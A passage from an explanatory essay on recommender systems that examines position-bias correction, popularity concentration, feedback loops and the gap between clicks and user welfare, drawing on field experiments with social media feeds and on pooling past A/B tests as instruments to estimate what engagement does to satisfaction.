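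At the end of the two years, customers who always followed the recommender had spread their purchases more evenly than those who never did, with individual Gini coefficients 11% to 35% lower, depending on the recommender. But for most recommenders, sales across the whole market became more concentrated. LightGCN, which learns from a network of customers and purchases, had the strongest effect. It recommended only the 20 most popular items, and customers' purchase histories became 110% more similar. With NeuMF, the most accurate recommender in the simulation, purchase histories became up to 33% less similar.

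*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, complicates the finding about individuals. It added listening histories from the music site Last.fm and measured diversity throughout the two years. Higher adoption still came with more varied individual choices, but at any fixed adoption rate, each person's choices became less varied over time. Market-wide concentration again increased in the Amazon data. With one recommender, the Gini coefficient across items was 0.71 when nobody followed its suggestions and 0.95 when everybody did. The changes on Last.fm were much smaller.

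The recommender may not cause all of the decline in individual variety. The paper reports the decline at every adoption rate tested, including zero, where simulated users ignore every recommendation. If their choices narrow even then, some of the narrowing must come from the rules for independent choice, which draw 40% of the options from a person's own past favourites.

Neither simulation includes a position effect. Items with high scores sell more, which loosely resembles the advantage of a high position, but reordering the list of 20 would not change a simulated customer's chance of choosing any item. Demand still becomes concentrated, even though there is no position bias to correct. The causes are the cut-off after 20 items, the recommenders' preference for items that are already popular, and customers' willingness to follow the scores. Real recommenders may have these problems in addition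 to position bias, so the simulations are a reason to expect only a partial improvement from correcting for position.

### Unequal exposure under accurate scores

Even a perfect correction leaves exposure unequal, because the slate still has a top position. Suppose A has a relevance of 0.20 and B has 0.19, and the company knows both values exactly, so it always puts A first. A gets 20 clicks per 100 displays and B gets 9.5, so a 5% advantage in relevance becomes a more than twofold advantage in clicks. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, make the same point about creators, for whom small differences in score can cause large differences in visibility.

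*On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) analyses a mathematical model of a market that always ranks products by their true quality. If buyers also respond to popularity, the best product almost surely ends up with the whole market. The outcome no longer depends on luck, but it is as unequal as possible.

Whether this is a problem depends on the goal. Buyers may be content with a market where the best product wins, although in the model everyone agrees on which product is best. Correcting clicks makes the scores more accurate but doesn't determine how much exposure each score should earn, so a platform that wants many sellers to survive would need a separate rule for sharing exposure, such as a minimum for each group of items.

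### Items that never appear

Item C has relevance 0.30 but has never appeared in a slate, so it has no clicks to reweight. A model might estimate its relevance from similar items, and correcting those items' clicks would improve the estimate. This does not help if C is unlike anything the recommender has displayed.

The company has to show C to some users to learn how relevant it is. Putting C in position 2 for 2% of 10,000 requests would give 200 displays and about 30 clicks. With the correct weight, its estimated relevance would be about 0.30, well above A's. Past ranking tests can provide such displays only if one of the rankers happened to rank C highly.

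### Changing tastes, departing users and adapting creators

The position-based model takes a user's relevance for an item as given. A correction can estimate it accurately at the time of the click, but cannot tell whether earlier recommendations helped to form it. De Pasquale and colleagues illustrate the difference with a recommender that handles a single topic. A user's interest x lies between 0 and 1, and moves towards each recommendation r:

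new x = (1 − α)x + αr

The recommender sets r to 1 if the user's interest x is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise, and α determines how strongly a recommendation influences the user. If α is 0.1, a user who starts at 0.55 reaches 0.84 after ten rounds, while a user who starts at 0.45 falls to 0.16. The users' interests diverge even though the recommender uses their exact values and there are no positions.

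In simulations by De Pasquale and colleagues, occasionally recommending something at random kept users away from the extremes but reduced engagement. The example is deliberately simple, and they acknowledge that people also engage with content they find offensive or disagree with. It also doesn't show how fast real tastes change. But it does show that a feedback loop can operate through users' preferences even when the recommender measures those preferences perfectly.

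Users can also leave. In another of their examples, 1,000 users are split almost equally into two groups. In each round, the recommender gives suitable recommendations to 50% of one group and 40% of the other, and the users who don't get one leave. Newcomers tend to resemble the users who remain, so the group that is served less well eventually shrinks to a small fraction of the total. A position correction might help if that group gets poor recommendations because the items it likes have been stuck in low positions, but it can't recover clicks from users who have already left.

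De Pasquale and colleagues describe creators responding to the recommender by moving towards formats and topics that attract high engagement, including sensational and emotionally charged material. A position correction could help a newcomer compete with an established creator whose early lead was due to luck. But it would also make exposure depend more closely on people's tendency to click, which would strengthen the incentive to produce whatever they click on most.

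## Where clicks and users' interests diverge

A perfect position correction recovers an item's relevance, but relevance is only a tendency to click. It does not measure whether the user was glad they clicked or how the click affected anyone else. If people tend to click on things they later regret, the correction measures that tendency more accurately, and the recommender then ranks by it.

Suppose a feed contains a bicycle repair guide and a misleading story about a local crime. The guide has relevance 0.20, and 10% of the people who click on it regret it. The story has relevance 0.30, and 60% of the people who click on it regret it. The story starts in position 2, which users examine half the time, so its click rate is 0.15 and an uncorrected recommender keeps the guide on top. The correction raises the story's score to 0.30 and moves it to the top.

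| Per 100 requests | No correction (guide on top) | Correction (story on top) |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the guide | 20 | 10 |
| Clicks on the story | 15 | 30 |
| All clicks | 35 | 40 |
| Clicks that users regret | 11 | 19 |
| Clicks that users do not regret | 24 | 21 |

Total clicks rise by 14%, so a live test that counted clicks would favour the correction, although users regret more clicks and welcome fewer.

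The correction can also help. If the story had relevance 0.15 and had started on top by luck, correcting for position would have moved it down. The outcome depends on how relevance is related to benefit:

expected benefit of showing an item in position k = p_k × r × b

Here b is the average benefit of a click, which is negative if clicks on the item do more harm than good. Correcting for position improves the estimate of r, but a click log contains no information about b. If a welcome click counts as +1 and a regretted click as −1, b is 0.8 for the guide and −0.2 for the story, so it would be best not to show the story.

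The benefit can also include effects on other people, such as someone the story wrongly accuses. A user who enjoys the story may never regret clicking on it, so even a perfect record of regret would leave out that harm.

### Twitter's ranking and users' stated preferences

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025) compared what Twitter's ranking selected with what users said they wanted to see.

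They recruited 806 American users in February 2023, a few months before Twitter became X. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets from the engagement-based feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, so a tweet's place in the feed could not affect its rating. The table shows how the engagement-based tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations (SD).

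| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or their own side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

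Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's ranking selected, so engagement was a somewhat useful guide to what they valued. For political tweets, however, they preferred the chronological selection. Twitter's internal tests had found that the engagement-based feed made people spend more time on the platform, so measuring time spent would not have revealed this preference.

We cannot tell from the audit how much of the difference a position correction would remove. The correction would move some angry tweets down if their high scores came partly from earlier high positions, but not if people are simply more inclined to respond to anger. That inclination probably accounts for at least part of the pattern. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker et al., 2026) cites a field experiment as causal evidence that toxic content attracts more engagement, and ProMarket's *How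 Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) describes a browser-extension study of this question.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and kept the ten that person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But the fall in hostility came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the other side remained about as common, presumably because readers did not mind them.

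Asking users what they want may therefore reduce content they regret without reducing content that harms others. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility and did not show people more content from their own side. These simulations are a limited guide to what a platform could do with its full supply of posts, because they had only 20 tweets to choose from, half of them selected for engagement. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

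### Field experiments on political attitudes

A reader's reaction to one tweet may not last. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds, removed reshared posts for others, and reduced posts from like-minded sources for a third group. Stray and colleagues report that none of these changes detectably affected polarization.

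Later experiments targeted hostile content more directly. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. Their software lowered posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes for some participants and raised them for others. Northeastern University reports that, on a 100-point scale, people's feelings towards the opposing party became about two points warmer when these posts moved down and two points cooler when they moved up.

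The software removed no posts, so the experiment resembles a test of position that measures attitudes instead of clicks. It suggests that moving a hostile post up can do a small harm that the post's click rate does not measure. A position correction would do that harm whenever it moved a hostile post up because people were more inclined to click on it than its low position had suggested.

Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer experiment on Facebook, X and Reddit, with 9,386 people over six months from September 2024. A control group kept the platforms' ordinary rankings, and the rest got one of five alternatives. Two of these moved constructive posts up, and one of them also moved toxic posts down. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties and the other with posts likely to appeal to both sides. The fifth added news from a balanced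 set of sources. The results below combine all five alternatives.

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Hostility between parties (affective polarization) | −0.027 SD |
| Positive experiences on the platforms | −0.038 SD |
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence | No significant effect |

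Polarization fell by about 1.5 points, measured as the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties, each rated out of 100. The effect is small, and polarization was one of ten main outcomes, which increases the chance that at least one would appear significant by luck. But the estimates for all five rankings pointed in the same direction, and the effect is similar in size to Piccardi and colleagues' result. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although those who dropped out did not differ measurably from those who stayed. The software also worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones still showed the ordinary feeds.

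Adding news reduced polarization by 0.044 SD but also lowered the index of positive experiences by 0.068 SD. The ranking that favoured constructive posts and moved toxic ones down reduced polarization by a similar amount, 0.042 SD, without a significant loss in experience. Northwestern University (2026) compared a feed designed to reduce the influence of extreme users with engagement-based and chronological feeds over two months, and reports that it cut exposure to toxic content while preserving enjoyment.

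Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 active users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off for people who had been using it had no significant effect on their views. Neither change significantly affected polarization, party identification or well-being.

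The difference may be due to the accounts that people followed. Participants who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists, and those accounts would still appear in a chronological feed. If feed algorithms have lasting effects like this, the earlier null results from switching them off on Facebook and Instagram do not show that they had no influence. However, only about 1,200 participants had started with X's chronological feed, and they had chosen it themselves, so they may have responded differently from other users.

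A recommender can change someone's political views, partly by influencing whom they follow. That change is not in itself a harm, but relevance does not measure it, and correcting clicks for position would not reverse the person's decisions about whom to follow.

### Long tests of content quality

Attitudes are hard to change and to measure, and platforms have more evidence on whether low-quality content eventually drives people away. They score posts for problems such as clickbait, spam and toxicity, and combine these *quality signals* with predicted engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects evidence on such signals from a workshop of 18 participants from platforms and research institutions. Many participants had found that posts with higher predicted engagement tended to have lower quality scores.

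The relationship between engagement and quality is difficult to measure from the posts that users see. Suppose half of all posts are engaging, half are high quality, and the two traits are unrelated. If a platform shows only the posts that have at least one of these traits, all of the unengaging posts it shows will be high quality, compared with half of the engaging ones. Engagement then appears to go with low quality, though the two are unrelated across all posts. This is another case of selection on being shown, so the workshop's evidence from displayed posts could exaggerate the conflict.

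Experiments avoid this problem. Facebook randomly assigned some users to a ranking with fewer quality signals. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. The largest effects came from switching off the signals for clickbait and for websites that exist mainly to show advertisements.

YouTube made the opposite change by lowering the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but it had recovered by three months and then rose above the level in a comparison group.

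Facebook's one-month result comes from a 2019 internal document, *First look at the minimum integrity holdout*, and the two-year result comes from a 2023 book by journalist Jeff Horwitz. YouTube's figures come from Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive at the company, whom John Doerr quotes in a 2017 book. Sigerson and colleagues repeat both cases and cite the earlier workshop for much of the detail, so their account is not independent confirmation. Neither workshop paper gives confidence intervals or the size of Facebook's decline after two years.

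Sigerson and colleagues note that companies often change what they test during a long experiment. If Facebook added or improved quality signals during the two-year comparison, the gap between the groups would reflect those changes as well as the original ones.

Still, the two cases suggest how a test of a corrected recommender could mislead its owners. If correcting for position moved clickbait up because people really were inclined to click on it, activity could rise during a test of a few weeks, and the losses might appear only later.

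### How often short-term and long-term effects disagree

Most participants in the workshop organised by Sigerson and colleagues did not think such reversals were common. They suspected that reversals are overrepresented in the public literature because they make better stories than results that stay the same.

Some company data support this view. Netflix reviewed 200 A/B tests and found that in 95% of them, it would have made the same decision about launching a change after two weeks as after two months. Microsoft researchers looked for an experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none. Google found that short-term effects usually had the same sign as long-term ones.

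These findings cover many kinds of change, most of which probably have little to do with content quality. Netflix's comparison also stopped at two months, which may have been too early to see a reversal like Facebook's. Companies tend to stop tests early if the effects are very large, and to reserve the longest tests for changes they consider important. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

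The participants named three kinds of change for which reversals are more likely: pricing, aggressive attempts to make money in games, and changes to quality or relevance signals. For example, when Facebook began sending users only the notifications it judged relevant, time spent fell at first but after a year was higher than in the control group. A position correction also changes a relevance signal, so it may be more prone to reversal than the average change.

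Engagement often predicts what keeps people on a platform. Cunningham and colleagues report that when researchers switched users to a semi-chronological feed in 2020, Facebook users spent 20% less time there over the next three months and Instagram users spent 10% less. People in Twitter's long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. Cunningham reports in *Ranking by Engagement* that users with engagement-ranked feeds consistently return more often over the long run.

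A chronological feed isn't necessarily healthier than a ranked one. In the 2020 experiments, switching to a chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. But the ranked feeds used quality signals as well as predicted engagement, so their better results can't be credited to predicted engagement alone.

Participants in the 2024 workshop had found that actions requiring effort or intent, such as writing a long comment, bookmarking a post or following its author, were better signs than other engagement that a user would keep coming back. A company could give these actions more weight, as well as correcting them for position. This would probably narrow the gap between r and benefit, though people can also write long comments in anger.

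### Continued use as a measure of welfare

Even a perfect forecast of who will still be using a platform in two years would not show whether the platform benefits them. YouTube has changed its measures several times. In 2012 it switched from maximizing clicks to maximizing a combination of clicks and watch time, which reduced clicks at first but increased retention. By 2019 it had added "quality watch time", a measure intended to identify videos that did more than keep people watching (Fortune, 2019).

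People can return to a platform out of habit, or because their friends and customers are there, while wishing they used it less. They can also use a product more because it has become worse. When Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant, people spent more effort refining their queries to complete the same task. They gradually came back less often, but in the short term the extra searching could have looked like greater interest.

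The experiments on X provide some direct evidence that use and welfare can change independently. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement without a significant change in well-being. That does not prove the extra use was worthless. Cunningham and colleagues found that changes to ranking typically shift broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months, which is too little for most experiments to detect. A 2018 Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being between users with a major ranking change and a group that had gone without it for six months.

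Asking users about individual posts gives clearer answers. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop already surveyed users with questions such as whether a post was worth their time. In a 15-day test, Facebook included predicted answers to that question when ranking political posts, which reduced views of misinformation by 12%.

Surveys cover only a tiny fraction of posts, so a model has to predict the answers for the rest. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained only about 4% of the variation. The answers also come from the people who saw the post. In the crime story example, survey answers could show that many readers regretted clicking, but they would not include the view of the person the story accused.

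## Pooling many past tests to estimate what engagement leads to

A company's records of past A/B tests may contain some evidence of whether people benefited from what they clicked on, which a click log alone can't show. Each test changed how much people clicked, commented or watched, and the company may also know whether they were satisfied or kept using the service. If tests that increased long comments tended to raise satisfaction, and tests that increased quick clicks tended to lower it, the company could give long comments more weight in its ranking and quick clicks less.

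Here the tests serve as instruments for engagement instead of position, so the analysis can include many tests that could not isolate the effect of position. For example, a new relevance model changes an item's audience and neighbours as well as its position, but that is not a problem here if the model affects satisfaction only through kinds of engagement that the company measured.

### Group averages as data

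Peysakhovich and Eckles designed their method for companies that have run hundreds of tests, most with very small effects, and have no usable record of what each test changed. Let X be a user's engagement, such as minutes of video watched, and Y the outcome, such as satisfaction. U is something the company can't observe that affects both, such as free time. For a user in test group g:

X = Z_g + ψU + noise

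Y = βX + γU + noise

Z_g is the effect on engagement of the version of the product that group g received. The company wants to know β, the effect of engagement on the outcome. ψ measures how strongly free time affects engagement, and γ measures how strongly it affects the outcome.

The first stage of 2SLS predicts each user's engagement from their group's average engagement. If the groups are the same size, the second stage is equivalent to a regression of average outcome on average engagement, with one row per group. A company therefore needs only a few thousand averages, which most testing systems already store, rather than the billions of rows used to compute them.

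### A bias that more tests do not remove

Random assignment gives every group the same free time on average, but any actual group will have slightly more or less than the others. A group that happens to have more free time will watch more and may also be more satisfied, even if the test changed nothing. When most tests have tiny effects, these chance differences account for much of the variation in viewing and satisfaction between groups.

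Peysakhovich and Eckles work out what happens as a company adds more and more tests of the same size:

bias = (γψσ_U² / n) / (ψ²σ_U² / n + σ_ε² / n + σ_Z²)

Here n is the number of users per group, σ_U² is the variance of free time, σ_ε² is the variance of the other noise in engagement, and σ_Z² is the variance of the tests' true effects. The number of tests does not appear in the formula. The table sets β, ψ, γ, σ_U² and σ_ε² to 1, so an unbiased estimate would be 1.

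| Standard deviation of test effects | Users per group | Bias | Estimate of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

If the tests have no effect, the bias is the same as in a plain regression across users. Making the tests' effects ten times larger reduces the bias as much as having 100 times as many users per group.

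A company can check for this problem by shuffling its users into fake test groups. Sigerson and colleagues point out that such groups show strong relationships between metrics even though no test has changed anything.

### Filtering out weak tests

Because large effects reduce the bias, a company may do better to leave out tests with small effects. Suppose each test has 10,000 users per group, and the effects have a standard deviation of 0.01 in 90% of the tests and 0.1 in the other 10%. Using every test gives a bias of 0.078, while using only that 10% gives 0.01.

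The company doesn't know which tests are strong, so Peysakhovich and Eckles calculate, for each group, the probability that chance alone would move average engagement as far from the norm as it actually moved. If that probability is above a threshold, they set the group's engagement to zero, which removes it from the regression. In the example, chance alone gives the group averages a standard deviation of 0.014. Keeping only groups that moved more than three times that far would retain about 8% of them and reduce the bias to about 0.02. Some bias remains because a few weak tests pass the filter by luck, and their averages are especially misleading.

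A stricter filter leaves fewer tests, which makes the estimate noisier. It also bases the estimate on unusually large changes. If the first extra minutes of video help people more than later ones, an effect estimated from large changes may not apply to small changes.

Analysts can't choose this threshold by the common method of checking which value best predicts held-out data. If those data include both engagement and satisfaction for the same users, an estimate inflated by free time will still predict well, because free time links the two in those data as well.

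Peysakhovich and Eckles instead split each test group in half at random. They estimate β from the first halves at several thresholds, use each estimate and the first half's engagement to predict the second half's outcome, and choose the threshold with the smallest squared error. Both halves received the same version of the product, but the chance differences in their users' free time are unrelated, so an inflated β no longer predicts better. In 500 simulations, ordinary cross-validation favoured almost no filtering, whereas this procedure favoured strong filtering and came close to minimising the error in β. A company that has kept only group averages can simulate the split if it knows how its metrics vary together across users.

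### The evaluation with Facebook tests

The filter works well only if a few tests have much larger effects than the rest. To check whether real tests are like this, Peysakhovich and Eckles looked at seven metrics that Facebook's analysts used, across 798 randomly assigned groups from a sample of the company's A/B tests. The tests had far more extreme effects than a normal distribution would produce.

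Peysakhovich and Eckles simulated the outcome, setting the effect of every metric on it to 1 and adding confounding that inflated some estimates and reduced others. Over 1,000 simulations, ordinary 2SLS had a mean squared error more than 70% lower than a plain regression's. Filtering reduced the error further, almost to the level possible if the tests' true effects on engagement were known. A Bayesian model also reduced the bias but gave much noisier estimates.

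These results show that the method can recover known effects when test effects are distributed like Facebook's. They provide no evidence about what any kind of engagement does to people. They also don't test the exclusion restriction, because the simulated tests could affect the outcome only through the seven metrics. The simulation treated each group's measured average as the test's true effect, but those averages included chance variation, so the simulated tests were probably a little stronger than the real ones.

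The filter was less useful in some entirely artificial data, where a test's effect on one metric was unrelated to its effects on the others. A test with a large effect on one metric then passed the filter and added noise from all the other metrics.

### Several kinds of engagement at once

Most tests are the "fat hand" interventions described earlier, which change several kinds of engagement at once. A single test cannot show which kind affected satisfaction, but several tests together might.

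| Test | Likes per user | Long comments per user | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +1 | +0.5 |
| B | +1 | +2 | +2.5 |

Let *a* be the effect on satisfaction of one more like and *b* the effect of one more long comment. Test A implies 2a + b = 0.5, and test B implies a + 2b = 2.5. The only solution is a = −0.5 and b = 1.5, so likes lower satisfaction and long comments raise it.

With two unknown effects, the company needs at least two tests that change likes and comments in different proportions. A test that added four likes and two comments would provide no new information, because it would just double test A's changes. Estimating the effects of 20 kinds of engagement requires at least 20 suitable tests, and in practice many more to average out the noise.

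Now suppose test B also removed scam advertisements, which nobody measured, and that this accounted for 0.9 of the 2.5 points. Engagement then contributed only 1.6 points, and the true effects are a = −0.2 and b = 0.9. The unmeasured change exaggerated both estimates, including the estimated harm from likes, although removing scams had nothing to do with likes.

Over hundreds of tests, such leaks cancel out if they are unrelated to the tests' effects on engagement, but in a recommender they probably are related. A test that raises clicks by promoting misleading headlines may also make people trust the site less, including people who see the headlines but never click. The regression would attribute that loss of trust to clicks and so undervalue clicks on honest headlines.

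### Jackknife estimators

Filtering discards most of the tests. A *jackknife* estimator can keep them by predicting each user's engagement from the average engagement of everyone else in the group. Ordinary 2SLS includes the user's own engagement in that average, so the user's free time affects both the prediction and the outcome. Leaving the user out keeps their free time from affecting the prediction.

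Splitting each group in half works in a similar way. The weakest tests in the earlier table have 10,000 users per group and effects with a standard deviation of 0.01. Across the full groups, average engagement has a variance of 0.0003 and a covariance with the average outcome of 0.0004, so the regression gives 1.33. If engagement is measured in one half of each group and the outcome in the other, the two measurements share only the test's effect, and their covariance is 0.0001. The covariance between the two halves' engagement is also 0.0001, so the ratio of the two covariances is 1, the correct answer.

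*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) extends this approach to effects that do not follow a straight line. For example, an extra hour of viewing might matter more to someone who watches one hour a week than to someone who watches 20. The paper proves that its estimator becomes accurate as tests accumulate, if the groups are large enough for the number of tests and the complexity of the curve. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects* (2024) addresses the same weak-test problem and describes an application at Netflix.

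Free time is also Bibaut and colleagues' main example of a confounder, since people with more of it watch more and are less likely to cancel. They also describe a more extreme possibility, the *surrogate paradox*. Suppose a new ranker leads 900 loyal subscribers to watch an extra hour a week. Another 100 subscribers, who were already thinking of leaving, watch half an hour less, and ten of them cancel. Average viewing rises by 0.85 hours, but the service loses 1% of its subscribers.

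The jackknife may not prevent this mistake, because it assumes that engagement's effect on the outcome can be separated from the hidden trait's effect. In the model Bibaut and colleagues use to illustrate this, an extra hour has the same average effect on a loyal subscriber as on a wavering one who watches the same amount. If the extra hour has a larger effect on the wavering subscriber, average effects from past tests may not predict the result of a new one.

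Bibaut and colleagues also show how to relax the exclusion restriction by using some short-term metrics as proxies for an effect that the others miss. For example, complaints might partly reflect a loss of trust. This works only if the proxies contain enough information about the missing effect.

### Predicting long-term outcomes

Companies often want to know whether people will still be using a service in a year, but most tests end within weeks. A *surrogate index* predicts a long-term outcome from several short-term ones. Chetty, Athey and colleagues developed the method in *The Surrogate Index* (2019) for problems such as estimating how early childhood programmes affect lifetime earnings, which can take decades to observe.

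The usual version fits an ordinary regression to historical data. It therefore requires that no unobserved factor affect both the short-term and long-term outcomes, and that the short-term outcomes capture the whole effect of the treatment. Using past tests as instruments removes the first requirement but not the second.

The second assumption is especially doubtful for recommenders. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* points out that companies intend changes to recommendation algorithms to remain in place long after a test ends. Users who see a new ranking during a two-week test will see it for many more weeks after launch, and those later weeks can affect them in ways the first two did not.

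*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested an ordinary regression of this kind at Netflix. The regression used a metric's values over the first 14 days to predict its average over 63 days. Decisions at two weeks usually agreed with those at two months. The data covered 1,098 test arms, all from tests of personalisation algorithms.

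The two methods agreed on about 95% of launch decisions. Of the changes predicted to be worth launching, 79% had a significant positive effect at two months, but the prediction identified only 65% of the changes that had this effect. These figures imply that about 10% of all changes had a significant positive effect, so a rule of never launching anything would have agreed with the two-month result about 90% of the time. However, no change predicted to be worth launching turned out to be significantly harmful.

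Zhang and colleagues calculate that a company could make up for the missed successes by running 53% more tests, and that two-week tests would allow up to four times as many. This is a reasonable argument for shorter tests, but the 63-day average was fairly easy to predict because it includes the 14 days used to predict it, and both measure the same thing. Predicting satisfaction from clicks would be much harder.

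*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) used predicted long-term outcomes to decide which customers to target in experiments meant to keep them from leaving. Sigerson and colleagues report that these choices performed much like choices based on the real outcomes, although the comparison had little statistical power.

### The Pandora experiment

A long experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service, shows how inaccurate methods without random assignment can be. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers almost 35 million listeners over 21 months from June 2014. Pandora randomly assigned them to nine advertising schedules, combining three, four or six breaks an hour with an average of one, 1.5 or two advertisements per break. Pandora did not always have an advertisement to fill a slot, so listeners heard fewer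 than planned, but the group with the heaviest schedule still heard 84% more advertisements per hour than the group with the lightest.

Goli and colleagues used the random assignment as an instrument for the number of advertisements each listener heard. They then analyzed only the 18 million listeners who kept the standard schedule, to see what the company would have concluded without the experiment.

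| Method | Change in listening hours per extra advertisement an hour |
|---|---|
| Random assignment as the instrument | −2.1% |
| Plain regression | −3.5% |
| Regression with controls for age, postcode and past listening | −6.3% |
| Average advertising in the listener's age group and region as the instrument | −11.5% |

The instrument in the last row relies on advertisers wanting some audiences more than others. For example, they might pay to reach 25- to 54-year-olds in New York more often than people of the same age in Los Angeles. The analysis controlled for age and postcode separately, so the estimate came from combinations of the two. The instrument had a first-stage F-statistic of 27,135, far above the usual minimum of 10, but the estimate was about 5.5 times too large.

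Goli and colleagues suggest that people of the same age may have different listening habits in different places, for reasons unrelated to advertising. Pandora's advertisers may also have contributed by capping how many times a day one person could hear the same campaign, as they often did, so that people who listened for hours ran out of advertisements. Groups that listened more would then have had fewer advertisements per hour *because* they listened more, and the average used as the instrument would reflect this.

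Some of the non-experimental estimates had the wrong sign, all of them from plain regressions rather than the instrument. One implied that breaks with two advertisements increased listening, but the experiment showed that each such break per hour reduced it by 4.1%. Others implied that more advertising reduced paid subscriptions, when it increased them.

The experiment is therefore evidence for using randomised tests as instruments and against using instruments that only seem random. Its nine schedules let Goli and colleagues estimate separate effects for breaks of one and two advertisements. Each group had about 1.8 million listeners, and the schedules differed greatly, so the weak-test bias was negligible. An archive of small product changes would rarely be as informative as this well-designed set of tests.

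The effect on listening kept growing for more than a year, and a test of a month or two would have measured only about a third of it. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a later experiment with more than seven million users, in which listening also took over a year to stabilise, while subscriptions took less than six months.

### Applying old results to new tests

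Sigerson and colleagues report that Meta already uses experiments as instruments to build a model that predicts long-term changes. Participants in their industry workshop generally preferred estimates learned from experiments to those learned from ordinary user data, but few companies have enough long-running experiments. Companies have especially little long-term evidence about serious mistakes, because they stop clearly harmful tests early.

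Estimates may not apply to a different type of change either. Participants warned that a relationship learned from tests of notifications could be very misleading for tests of ranking. Even within one type, a relationship can stop holding once employees start to exploit it. One participant imagined a company that finds engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60, and so starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. Engagement on day 7 would rise, but the company would have no reason to expect engagement on day 60 to rise too.

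The sample of users can cause a similar problem. Short tests include too many very active users and can miss people who don't visit during the test. If a recommender has already driven some people away, a two-week test may contain little information about what would bring them back.

### Using the estimates to set a recommender's weights

Pooled tests could provide better weights for the engagement predictions that a recommender adds up to rank posts. Return to the bicycle guide and the misleading crime story, which have relevance 0.20 and 0.30. Suppose past tests show that reading a post for at least a minute raises satisfaction by 1 point, and leaving sooner lowers it by 0.5. If 75% of people who click on the guide stay for a minute, but only 20% of those who click on the story do, the scores are:

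guide: 0.20 × (0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.125

story: 0.30 × (0.20 × 1 − 0.80 × 0.5) = −0.06

The guide now ranks first, even though more people would click on the story. The company would still need to correct the predictions for position, because the weights don't remove the advantage of having started at the top.

This works because people respond to the two posts in measurably different ways. If readers of the crime story were angry enough to finish it, the story would score higher than the guide again. A pooled estimate gives the average effect of a kind of engagement across all the posts that past tests affected. It can't be used to distinguish a helpful post from a misleading one that produces the same mix of clicks, comments and reading time. If a company measures only clicks, a positive weight doesn't change the order of posts, because it multiplies every score by the same number.

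The choice of outcome also matters. At Pandora, one extra ad an hour raised the share of listeners with a paid subscription by 0.15 percentage points, but it also raised the share who had stopped listening by 0.34 points. A company that counted only subscriptions would have concluded that more frequent ads were good for listeners. Continued use is a better measure here, but it does not show whether people benefit.

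To learn what serves users' interests, a company would therefore need to ask them the same questions in every test. It would need to survey a random sample of everyone assigned to each group, including those who have stopped visiting, and continue for months after the test began. Pooling allows each survey to be smaller because no single test has to produce a significant result. If engagement and satisfaction are both measured in standard deviations across users, 200 groups with 1,000 answers each would give a standard error of about 0.02 on the effect of one kind of engagement on satisfaction, provided the tests' effects on that engagement had a standard deviation of 0.1. If that standard deviation were 0.01, the standard error would be about 0.22, probably too large to be useful. Reducing it to 0.02 would take 100,000 answers per group, or 20 million in total.

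A company could reduce the weak-test bias by measuring engagement only among users it did not survey, since chance differences in their free time would be unrelated to those among survey respondents. But a ranker can also change who responds. If unhappy users ignore the survey, a harmful ranker may appear to have raised satisfaction.

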